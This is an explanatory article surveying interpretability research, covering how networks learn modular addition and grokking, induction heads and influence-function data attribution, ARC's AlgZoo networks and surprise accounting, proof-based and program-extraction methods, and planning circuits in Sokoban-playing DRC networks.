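Suppose two frequencies in one neuron start at the same size, one aligned and the other 60° out of alignment. Since cos 60° is 0.5, the second starts out growing half as fast. Growth also depends on current size, so the first frequency's lead compounds. A frequency more than 90° out of alignment shrinks until its phases have turned to within 90°. The frequencies do not affect one another at this stage. He et al. call this competition a lottery in which each frequency's ticket is its starting size and alignment.

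### How unreliable neurons add up to a reliable answer

A neuron that has settled on one frequency is still a poor adder. For candidate j, a squaring neuron contributes an amount proportional to

cos(w(x+y−j)) + 2cos(wj+2φ) + cos(w(x+y+j)+4φ).

The first term is the score from the rotation algorithm, which is highest for the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, a neuron with frequency 1 and phase 0 scores the right answer, 1, at 3.23 and the wrong answer, 0, at 3.73.

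Three more neurons, with phases of 45°, 90° and 135°, correct the mistake. Together, the four neurons give the right answer a score of 4 and the wrong one 3.46. These are exactly four times the rotation scores of 1 and 0.866, because the error terms cancel. He et al. call this majority voting, although the network adds up the neurons' contributions.

They proved that when squaring neurons cover every frequency equally and their phases are evenly spread, the total has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the main peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 10 and 18. The false peaks arise because each neuron's signal weakens as x and y approach opposite sides of its circle. This weakening also distinguishes Pizza from Clock.

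Chance determines which frequency comes to dominate each neuron, independently of the other neurons, so with 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency is likely to dominate at least one. This may be why the single-layer networks without trained embeddings in McCracken and colleagues' study used every frequency. It doesn't explain why networks with trained embeddings end up using only a few.

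### What He and colleagues proved and what they observed

The proofs about training apply to networks whose neurons square their input, start with tiny parameters and see all the pairs during training. They don't cover grokking, which requires unseen pairs. They describe the early stage, when the network still gives every candidate nearly the same score. One theorem shows that if all frequencies start at the same size, the best-aligned one will very probably dominate. The growth equations suggest that a larger starting size also helps, and He and colleagues found in experiments that both size and alignment mattered, but the theorem doesn't cover the effect of size.

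Knowledge of the ReLU network with 512 neurons therefore comes mostly from observation. Squaring neurons are easier to analyse but train badly, since a few of them grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. The best evidence that the theory carries over to ReLUs comes from He and colleagues, who trained a network with ReLUs and then replaced them with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x², x⁴ or the absolute value, and fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The network seems to depend on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative totals alike, which squaring also provides.

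Their account of grokking is observational as well. They trained the ReLU network on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. By about step 2,200, the network had memorised the training pairs, and each neuron's eventual dominant frequency was already visible among the remnants of the others. Weight decay then removed the others while the dominant frequency kept growing, and the test loss dropped sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay was almost the only force left, and the last errors disappeared slowly.

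The network first memorised training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 9 + 5 and 5 + 9. Around step 1,000, its accuracy on the other training pairs had fallen to zero, and it memorised them only afterwards.

### Phases already present in networks that only memorise

If the winning frequencies and phases are decided early, they should be readable before the network generalises. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested this on networks with 256 ReLU neurons that learn addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs. These networks have separate input weights for the two numbers, so a neuron's output phase should equal the sum of its two input phases, and it did in the neurons with a clear wave.

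Swaroop saved a copy of each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs. At that point, the networks got none of the unseen pairs right. Swaroop then recorded each neuron's strongest frequency and three phases, discarded everything else, and built a new network out of clean waves of equal size. The rebuilt networks averaged 85.2% accuracy on the unseen pairs.

A second experiment gave a more dramatic result, but in networks that never grok. Swaroop gave 30% of the training pairs wrong answers and let training run to the end. The resulting networks scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, less than the 1% expected from guessing, while idealised versions built from their frequencies and phases reached 95.8%. The same procedure applied to random weights produced networks that did no better than guessing, so the information must have come from training.

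Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already has. The memorising networks do contain the phases, but Swaroop supplied much of the algorithm, including the rules that each neuron carries one wave and that all the waves are equally strong. When Swaroop kept the sizes and biases that the memorising networks had learned, accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on how many training answers were wrong. So before grokking, the weights contain most of what the procedure needs, although the network's own answers don't yet follow it. Nanda's team saw no use of the key frequencies during memorisation, possibly because restricted loss takes weak waves at their actual strength, whereas Swaroop's rebuilding strengthens them.

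### Does the learning rule choose the procedure?

All these networks learned by gradient descent or a refinement of it. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, both in how training calculates a correction for each neuron and in how it turns corrections into updates. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31.

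Every update rule that led to grokking produced the same rotation algorithm, and the team's checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. The rules differed in how many neurons carried it. Under Adam, the usual refinement of gradient descent, the first layer's outgoing weights were spread as widely as if 154 neurons shared them equally and the rest had none. When the researchers rescaled the updates to be equally strong for every neuron, that number rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

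The explanation again involves weight decay. A neuron stays in use if its corrections are strong compared with the pull of the decay. To test this, Sager and colleagues adjusted only the decay on each neuron, and the procedure spread just as widely. When they equalised the corrections but kept each neuron's ratio of correction to decay, the procedure stayed concentrated. In a network trained with Adam, nearly all the neurons were in use when it first fitted its training pairs, and the procedure became concentrated in fewer of them during the delay before the network generalised.

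The size of the circuit affects how quickly the network can learn its next task. Networks with the concentrated version later learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for networks with the spread-out version, largely because the concentrated version left neurons nearly idle and available for the new task.

Some learning rules never led to grokking. One used only the sign of each correction, and another sent errors backwards through fixed random weights. Networks trained with either rule fitted the training pairs, but their accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. In these experiments, the learning rule determined whether the network found the rotation algorithm and how widely that algorithm was spread, but not which general algorithm it found. The network's design can have more influence on which algorithm it finds, since Zhong and colleagues moved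 networks from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm by restricting attention.

### Induction heads

Researchers studying language models have no theory like He and colleagues' that predicts a winner from the starting values. The best-known part of these models' training history concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Okafor resigned" and "Okafor" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "resigned" comes next. In the simplest version, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the word before it. The induction head then finds a position whose mark matches the current word and copies the word there.

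In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads appear abruptly during training. They linked these heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. Their evidence was largely that the heads and this ability developed together.

Researchers can study such changes by comparing saved copies of a model, called checkpoints. Looking for features in each checkpoint separately produces lists that are hard to match. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that rebuilds the activations of several checkpoints from one shared list of features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has separate output weights for each checkpoint, and their size shows how strongly the feature is present there. If a feature's weights are tiny for an early checkpoint and large for a later one, it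 emerged between them. This method can show between which checkpoints a feature emerged, but it doesn't identify what in the training data produced it.

### Tracing a mechanism to its training examples

Training-data attribution tries to make that link. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines an example's influence as the extent to which giving it more or less weight in training changes a chosen behaviour. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example, which means one new training run per example. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

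influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The term ∇L(z) lists how the loss on training example z responds to each parameter, and ∇L(q) does the same for the test case q. Without the middle term, the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) give 4, so training on one example should help with the other. The lists (1, 2) and (2, −1) give 0. The table H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and dividing by it discounts changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. For a model with 14 million parameters, the full table would have about 200 trillion entries, so researchers use approximations.

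Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied this method to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They replaced the test case with a measure of a head's behaviour and scored the training data from the period when the heads form. Many of the highest-ranked samples were repetitive, including XML and LaTeX files and one sample that consisted only of "Aczg" repeated.

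Chen and colleagues then trained the models again. When they blocked learning from the top samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to randomly chosen samples had little effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which is better evidence of a link than the earlier correlation but still not conclusive. Repetitive text might improve a model's use of context in other ways, and they accept that there may be a hidden common cause.

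Their other results make it hard to say that any particular texts caused the heads. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the intervention, and they continued to develop even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of samples. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and those from before or after the sudden change worked as well as those from the middle of it. Chen and colleagues infer that heads form by steady accumulation and appear suddenly once that accumulation passes a threshold. If so, the influential samples mainly affect how fast the heads form, and the heads form because repetition is common throughout the training text.

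### How reliable and how costly attribution is

Chen and colleagues' retraining tested one mechanism. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in which they knew which training sentences should matter. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

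For the largest model trained on general text, the best method scored 86% on sentences like "There are few cars". It scored only 30% on reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best score was 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

These scores probably understate the method's value, because other sentences can teach the same pattern indirectly. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it connects "boy" with "his". The results for facts are more troubling. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so many facts may have no small set of sources.

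There are also theoretical reasons for caution. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The effect of removing one example also depends heavily on the randomness of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data.

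Attribution needs a separate gradient for every training example and every test case. *Influcoder* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive for the training sets of modern language models, and instead trains a small network to imitate attribution's rankings of training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, on models the size of GPT-2, and scored only a sample of the text, about five million sentences. Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not have the resources to retrain the models to test the rankings.

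## A 432-parameter network that resists full explanation

The addition networks have more than 200,000 parameters, but researchers could recognise their method because it uses familiar trigonometry. Some far smaller networks have proved harder to explain. The best examples are in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group working on the theory of AI alignment, released it in January 2026. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers think they fully understand the 10-parameter network in this family and more or less understand the one with 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed to explain it fully.

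ARC argues that the field has spent too little time fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should presumably be able to explain the AlgZoo networks first.

### Ten parameters, worked by hand

The second-largest networks are recurrent and read one number at each step, using the rule

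h(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh·h(t) + W_hi·x(t))

Here x(t) is the number the network reads at step t, and h(t) is the hidden state, the activations it carries forward, which start at zero. The table W_hi sets how the new number affects each neuron, and W_hh sets how the old activations affect the new ones. After the last number, a third table, W_oh, turns the hidden state into one score for each position in the list. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

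The smallest network that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. After analysing the trained network, ARC wrote a cleaner version by hand in which every parameter is 1 or −1. If A and B are the two neurons and x is the new number, the update is

new A = ReLU(x − A + B)

new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)

and the scores are A − B for the first position and B − A for the second.

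| Input | After the first number | After the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | A = 3, B = 0 | A = ReLU(5 − 3 + 0) = 2, B = ReLU(−5 + 3 − 0) = 0 | 2 and −2 | First position, which holds 3 |
| (5, 3) | A = 5, B = 0 | A = ReLU(3 − 5 + 0) = 0, B = ReLU(−3 + 5 − 0) = 2 | −2 and 2 | Second position, which holds 3 |

After the first step, A − B equals the first number even if that number is negative, because B then holds its absolute value. The second step compares the two numbers by putting their difference in A if the second is larger and in B if the first is larger, leaving the other at zero. The hand-built network is therefore right on every pair of different numbers. The trained one has the same pattern of signs but less tidy values, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

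### Two standards for an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network's success as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, meaning a figure deduced from the parameters without sampling the network's outputs. Such an estimate can be very poor. For example, the 432-parameter network chooses among ten positions, so someone who hasn't looked inside it might estimate its accuracy at 10%, when its real accuracy is 95.3%.

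ARC's first standard compares the estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on random lists and counts the right answers. For the 432-parameter network, sampling 10,000 lists gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. Each list requires about 2,900 multiplications, so a laptop can run the whole test in well under a second. A mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate, by mean squared error, for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such a method always exists if it is given suitable advice about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

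*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a rule that required only a short, fast and accurate estimate would accept a method that simply stored the right answer. In AlgZoo, the method must do well on average over networks trained from different random starts or, to save computation, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

Sampling takes little compute, but 10,000 samples reveal very little about a mistake that happens once in a million inputs, so trying to beat sampling makes more sense for rare failures. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hope of estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically without a single example of it doing so. He admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but says the word rules out assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The same applies to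 a network's parts. Seeing two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs doesn't establish that they are correlated, because the correlation has to follow from the weights.

The second standard, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of the network's success still looks like coincidence. Correctly calling a fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries ten. The total is the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation relies on plus the surprise that remains once one has the explanation.

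The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that returns TRUE for all 256 possible settings. Without any explanation, this is like 256 coin tosses all landing heads, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Noting this adds 1 bit to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate adds another 22 bits to the explanation but reduces the remaining surprise to zero, because a statement or its negation is always true. The total is then 23 bits.

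ARC defines a full understanding of a network as a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training produces unlikely arrangements of parameters, and a full explanation should rely on no more coincidences than training had to produce.

### The 40-bit explanation

In the trained ten-parameter network, each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. This divides all possible pairs into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a·x₀ − b·x₁, where a and b are positive constants. In four regions, knowing which of a and b is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The other two regions contain the pairs of nearly equal numbers, where perfect accuracy would require a and b to be identical. They match to within about 1 part in 2,048, which implies an error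 rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

| Step in the explanation | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons to get an equivalent, tidier network | 0 bits |
| Check the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four recurrent ones is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Deduce the six regions from those signs and sizes | 0 bits |
| Check which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 bits |
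| Check that a and b match to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | About 22 bits |
| Surprise remaining in the accuracy | About 0 bits |
| Total | About 40 bits |

This explanation also passes the sampling test easily, because it takes a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The comparison with training is looser, since ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. Nobody measured that optimisation, so the verdict of full understanding is uncertain even in the simplest case.

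Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 neurons is either on or off at each of ten steps, which gives 160 on-or-off states for each list. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so an explanation that listed them would contain far more bits than the weights.

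| | 10 parameters | 32 parameters | 432 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Numbers in the list | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the trained network | About 99.99% | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | 100% | 99.99% | 99%, with 22 neurons |
| Estimate compared with sampling | Much more efficient | Roughly equal | No adequate estimate |
| ARC's verdict | Fully understood | More or less understood | Not understood |

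### Running maxima in the largest network

ARC instead looked for neurons whose activations had a simple meaning. It found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, that depend almost entirely on one another and on the incoming number. Their weights, after rescaling, are close to 1, −1 or 0. With those values rounded, and with N2 standing for the activation of neuron 2 and so on, the updates are

new N2 = N2 + N4

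new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

The list 6, 9, 5, 3 shows what they do.

| After reading | N2 | N4 | N6 | N7 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum: 6, 9, 9, 9. The other three neurons each hold a maximum minus the latest number. In the last row, the latest number is 3, so neuron 7's value of 6 represents a maximum of 6 + 3 = 9 over the whole list. Neuron 6's maximum leaves out the 5, the second most recent number, and is also 9. Neuron 1's maximum leaves out the 9, the third most recent, and is 3 + 3 = 6.

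These leave-one-out maxima are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In that case, the new maximum is the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built its 22-neuron network by hand.

Five of the trained network's 16 neurons have been decoded, but most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they do not separate into small groups. ARC could not match most of these 11 to neurons in the hand-built network, so the two networks may solve the problem in different ways. The decoded neurons' weights are also only roughly 1, −1 or 0, and the effect of rounding them grows as each neuron builds on others. No one has yet been able to calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy from what the five neurons do.

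### What readers found

ARC asked others to try, and some did in the discussion of *AlgZoo* on the forum LessWrong. One reader modelled the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% on some subsets. This fits ARC's account, since a leave-one-out maximum is the largest number, or the second-largest if the largest is left out. The model also covers neuron 8, which ARC had not decoded.

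A longer analysis by Keane covered the whole network. When Keane replaced every number except the two largest with zero, accuracy rose to 100%, so the network's mistakes seem to come from interference by the smaller numbers. Almost every ablation did serious damage, which suggests there is no small circuit to isolate. The hidden state follows a spiral as the network reads, and the output table converts the hidden state's angle into a position. The main spiral is the same whichever of the two largest numbers came first. A correction about a quarter as large helps the network choose between their positions.

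ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. The pattern is fairly stable after a large number arrives, so one can combine several steps into a single linear calculation. This may offer a way to deduce the network's behavior instead of just describing it, but Keane posted results only about the network's internal dynamics, with no estimate of its accuracy. No solution to ARC's challenge seems to have appeared since. The software library candle-mi now includes surprise accounting for AlgZoo networks, but this only scores explanations.

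### Progress on untrained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made more progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of a network with random weights without running it. The method approximates the distribution of activations at each layer and uses it to approximate the next layer's. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In June, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) opened a contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

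The method works because activations in a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve, so tracking the largest deviations from that shape is enough. Training can make particular, more complicated deviations important. ARC hopes to record these as training adds them, but has not yet shown how. The method therefore doesn't solve the 432-parameter network, which is trained and has only 16 neurons, too few to count as wide.

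A further setback came in December, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026). The conjecture was that mechanistic methods could always beat sampling by a certain margin, which would have given the team a formal substitute for the vague word "mechanistic". The team verified the counterexample in the proof-checking language Lean. The matching sampling principle still stands, because it requires only that mechanistic methods do as well as sampling. But whether a method counts as mechanistic is still a matter of judgement.

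### Proofs of accuracy

An earlier project sought guarantees instead of estimates, which can be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The longest proofs check every input and give the exact accuracy, while the shortest show only that accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs in between use some understanding of the network to avoid checking every input.

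The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Proof length and tightness therefore offer a way to grade an explanation without relying on anyone's sense of whether it is clear. Wu and colleagues later used this method to compare the rival accounts of networks that combine rearrangements.

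The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, the many small interactions that play no part in the algorithm. Suppose that 100 such interactions can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their directions were random, the typical total would be 1, but if they all pushed the same way, it would be 10. A proof must allow for 10 unless it shows that the interactions don't all push the same way, and these allowances compound from one part of the network to the next.

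ARC supported this work but thinks that proof is too strict for large networks, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody can prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. ARC instead makes estimates that allow this kind of assumption until someone points out a pattern that contradicts it. For the same network that finds the largest number, these estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did. But unlike a correct proof, an estimate can overstate the accuracy if it overlooks some structure.

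### Extracting a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system designed to produce a readable program instead. MIPS first searches for the simplest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies it further. If the inputs are whole numbers or symbols, the network's hidden states tend to form a limited number of clusters. MIPS labels the clusters with whole numbers or bits and records in a table which cluster follows which for each input. Finally, it looks for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes it as Python code.

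Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Its hidden states might form two clusters, labelled 0 for even and 1 for odd. Reading a 1 moves the network to the other cluster and reading a 0 leaves it where it is, so the transition table reduces to "new state = state XOR input".

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that wrote code from descriptions of the tasks, solved 30. Each solved tasks the other did not, 13 for MIPS and 11 for GPT-4. Language models have improved greatly since, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach would do better today. The more lasting result is that MIPS obtained its programs from trained networks, without learning from human-written code.

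Without changes, the method probably wouldn't work on ARC's networks. Their inputs can be any real numbers, and a neuron that stores a running maximum can take any non-negative value, so there is no short list of states to label. Transformers pose a similar problem because their hidden states don't cluster as neatly, and scaling MIPS to them was still a major challenge for its creators.

### Is ARC's standard too strict?

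People can learn a lot about a network without meeting either of ARC's standards. Keane's finding that the smaller numbers cause the mistakes is useful for predicting which lists will be difficult, but it doesn't count toward the standards until someone uses it to calculate a figure for accuracy. Matching a test that takes a fraction of a second is also an odd requirement if the goal is to understand how a small network works.

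A method could also meet the sampling standard without helping people understand the network. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation is meant for an algorithm to read, and it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong name for this. So failing ARC's test doesn't show that the 432-parameter network is beyond human understanding, and passing it would not amount to reconstructing the algorithm in a form people can read.

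A numerical standard still has an advantage over the usual practice of explaining the parts that look tidy, because the attempt to calculate accuracy shows how much of the trained network is unexplained. Without that attempt, the five decoded neurons look like the beginning of a complete account, and an attractive 22-neuron network seems to confirm it. The rearrangement networks are another reason to want a stricter test, since a wrong account of them could pass causal tests.

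ARC considers the larger project a gamble. In *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, its new executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network.

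### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Any general method for finding circuits also faces mathematical limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied questions such as whether an MLP has a circuit of a given size that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. Many of these questions are NP-hard, which means a fast general method for answering them would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Others are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, which is probably worse. A typical problem of that type is to decide whether there is some choice, here a circuit, that works for every possible input.

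Some questions are also W[1]-hard, so searching only for small circuits is probably still unmanageable in large networks. Accepting approximate answers doesn't always help either. But some more modest questions can be answered efficiently, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

These hardness classifications do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how much time certain logic problems require. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. NP-hardness still rules out a fast general method if P and NP differ, which remains an open question. If the hypothesis had been true, W[1]-hard problems would have had no fast general method even for small circuits. The refutation removes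 that argument but doesn't show that such a method exists.

These results concern the worst case over all possible networks, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze. They also don't explain why the 432-parameter network is hard to understand. It has only 16 neurons, so a computer could quickly test all 65,536 subsets of them. Since almost every ablation damages the network, the search would probably return nearly all the neurons, and the researchers would still have to work out what they compute together.

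## Planning learned by networks that play Sokoban and chess

ARC's researchers tried to explain everything that a very small network does. With bigger networks, it is more practical to ask only whether the network plans and, if so, how. A conventional chess program plans because its programmers gave it the rules and a procedure for searching through possible continuations. Several teams have looked for a similar procedure inside networks that were never given one.

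### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and tries to push every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Two teams studied DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) networks, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. These networks learn by trial and error, through model-free reinforcement learning. The network picks moves and receives rewards, with a small penalty for every step, and training makes well-rewarded moves more likely. "Model-free" means that nobody supplies a component that predicts how a move will change the board.

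Like ARC's networks, a DRC is recurrent, but its hidden state has the shape of the board. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and a channel is a grid with one activation for every square. The network computes a square's new activations from the old ones on that square and its neighbours, using small tables of weights, called kernels, that are the same for every square. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

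DRC networks solve more levels if they have to wait before acting. This looks like planning, though a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internal workings of one such network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its moves accordingly.

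### Reading a plan from the activations

The team guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never.

They trained linear probes to look for the answers. A probe multiplies the 32 activations at one square by a set of learned weights for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. It has only 160 weights, so it can compute little on its own. These probes did far better than probes that were given only the board, so the network must have computed most of the information itself.

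The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. From one tick to the next, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that turned out to be blocked, or two boxes exchanged targets. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves steadily better over the 15 extra ticks.

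To check whether the agent acts on these plans, the team edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels the agent had to choose its own path, and in another 200 it had to choose a path for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar strength.

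| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's path, probe's patterns | Box's path, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, so even a random disturbance can divert the agent if it is strong enough. The 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is therefore fairly weak evidence that the activations guide the agent. The results for the third layer are much harder to explain any other way.

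Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first fifth of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more clearly solved more extra levels when given time to wait. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the network using that time to improve its plans.

### Channels that store routes

The probes combine all 32 channels in a layer, so they do not show how the network itself stores a route or where the arrows come from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of this for another DRC network. They found that no probe is needed, because many single channels each represent one direction of movement. For example, one channel is strongly active on the squares from which a box will later move right.

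The team inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty represent the future paths of boxes, ten represent the agent's path, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 the path channels. Of the others, eight represent the next action and eight mark the locations of objects, mainly targets. The team found no pattern in the remaining 21.

Some path channels represent the near future, and others represent events more than ten steps away. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second box's direction in a long-term channel, then moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

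To test the labels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps but let the network recompute the rest from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap could be because there are more path channels, but doing the same to a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

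Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to try to change the agent's next action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% when they used probes. They think the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. Hu and colleagues' distinction between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses therefore matters in practice. The agent channels probably scored lower than the box channels because they affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

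### How routes grow and how the network drops them

Because the plan was stored in identifiable channels, the researchers could read the kernels connecting those channels as steps in an algorithm. In an idealised example of the main step, a box stands on square 1 of an open row and its target is square 6. The first kernels, which respond to the picture of the board, activate the "push right" channel on square 1 and on square 5, from which one push reaches the target. Other kernels then extend the plan from both ends toward the middle, in this example by one square per update.

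| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

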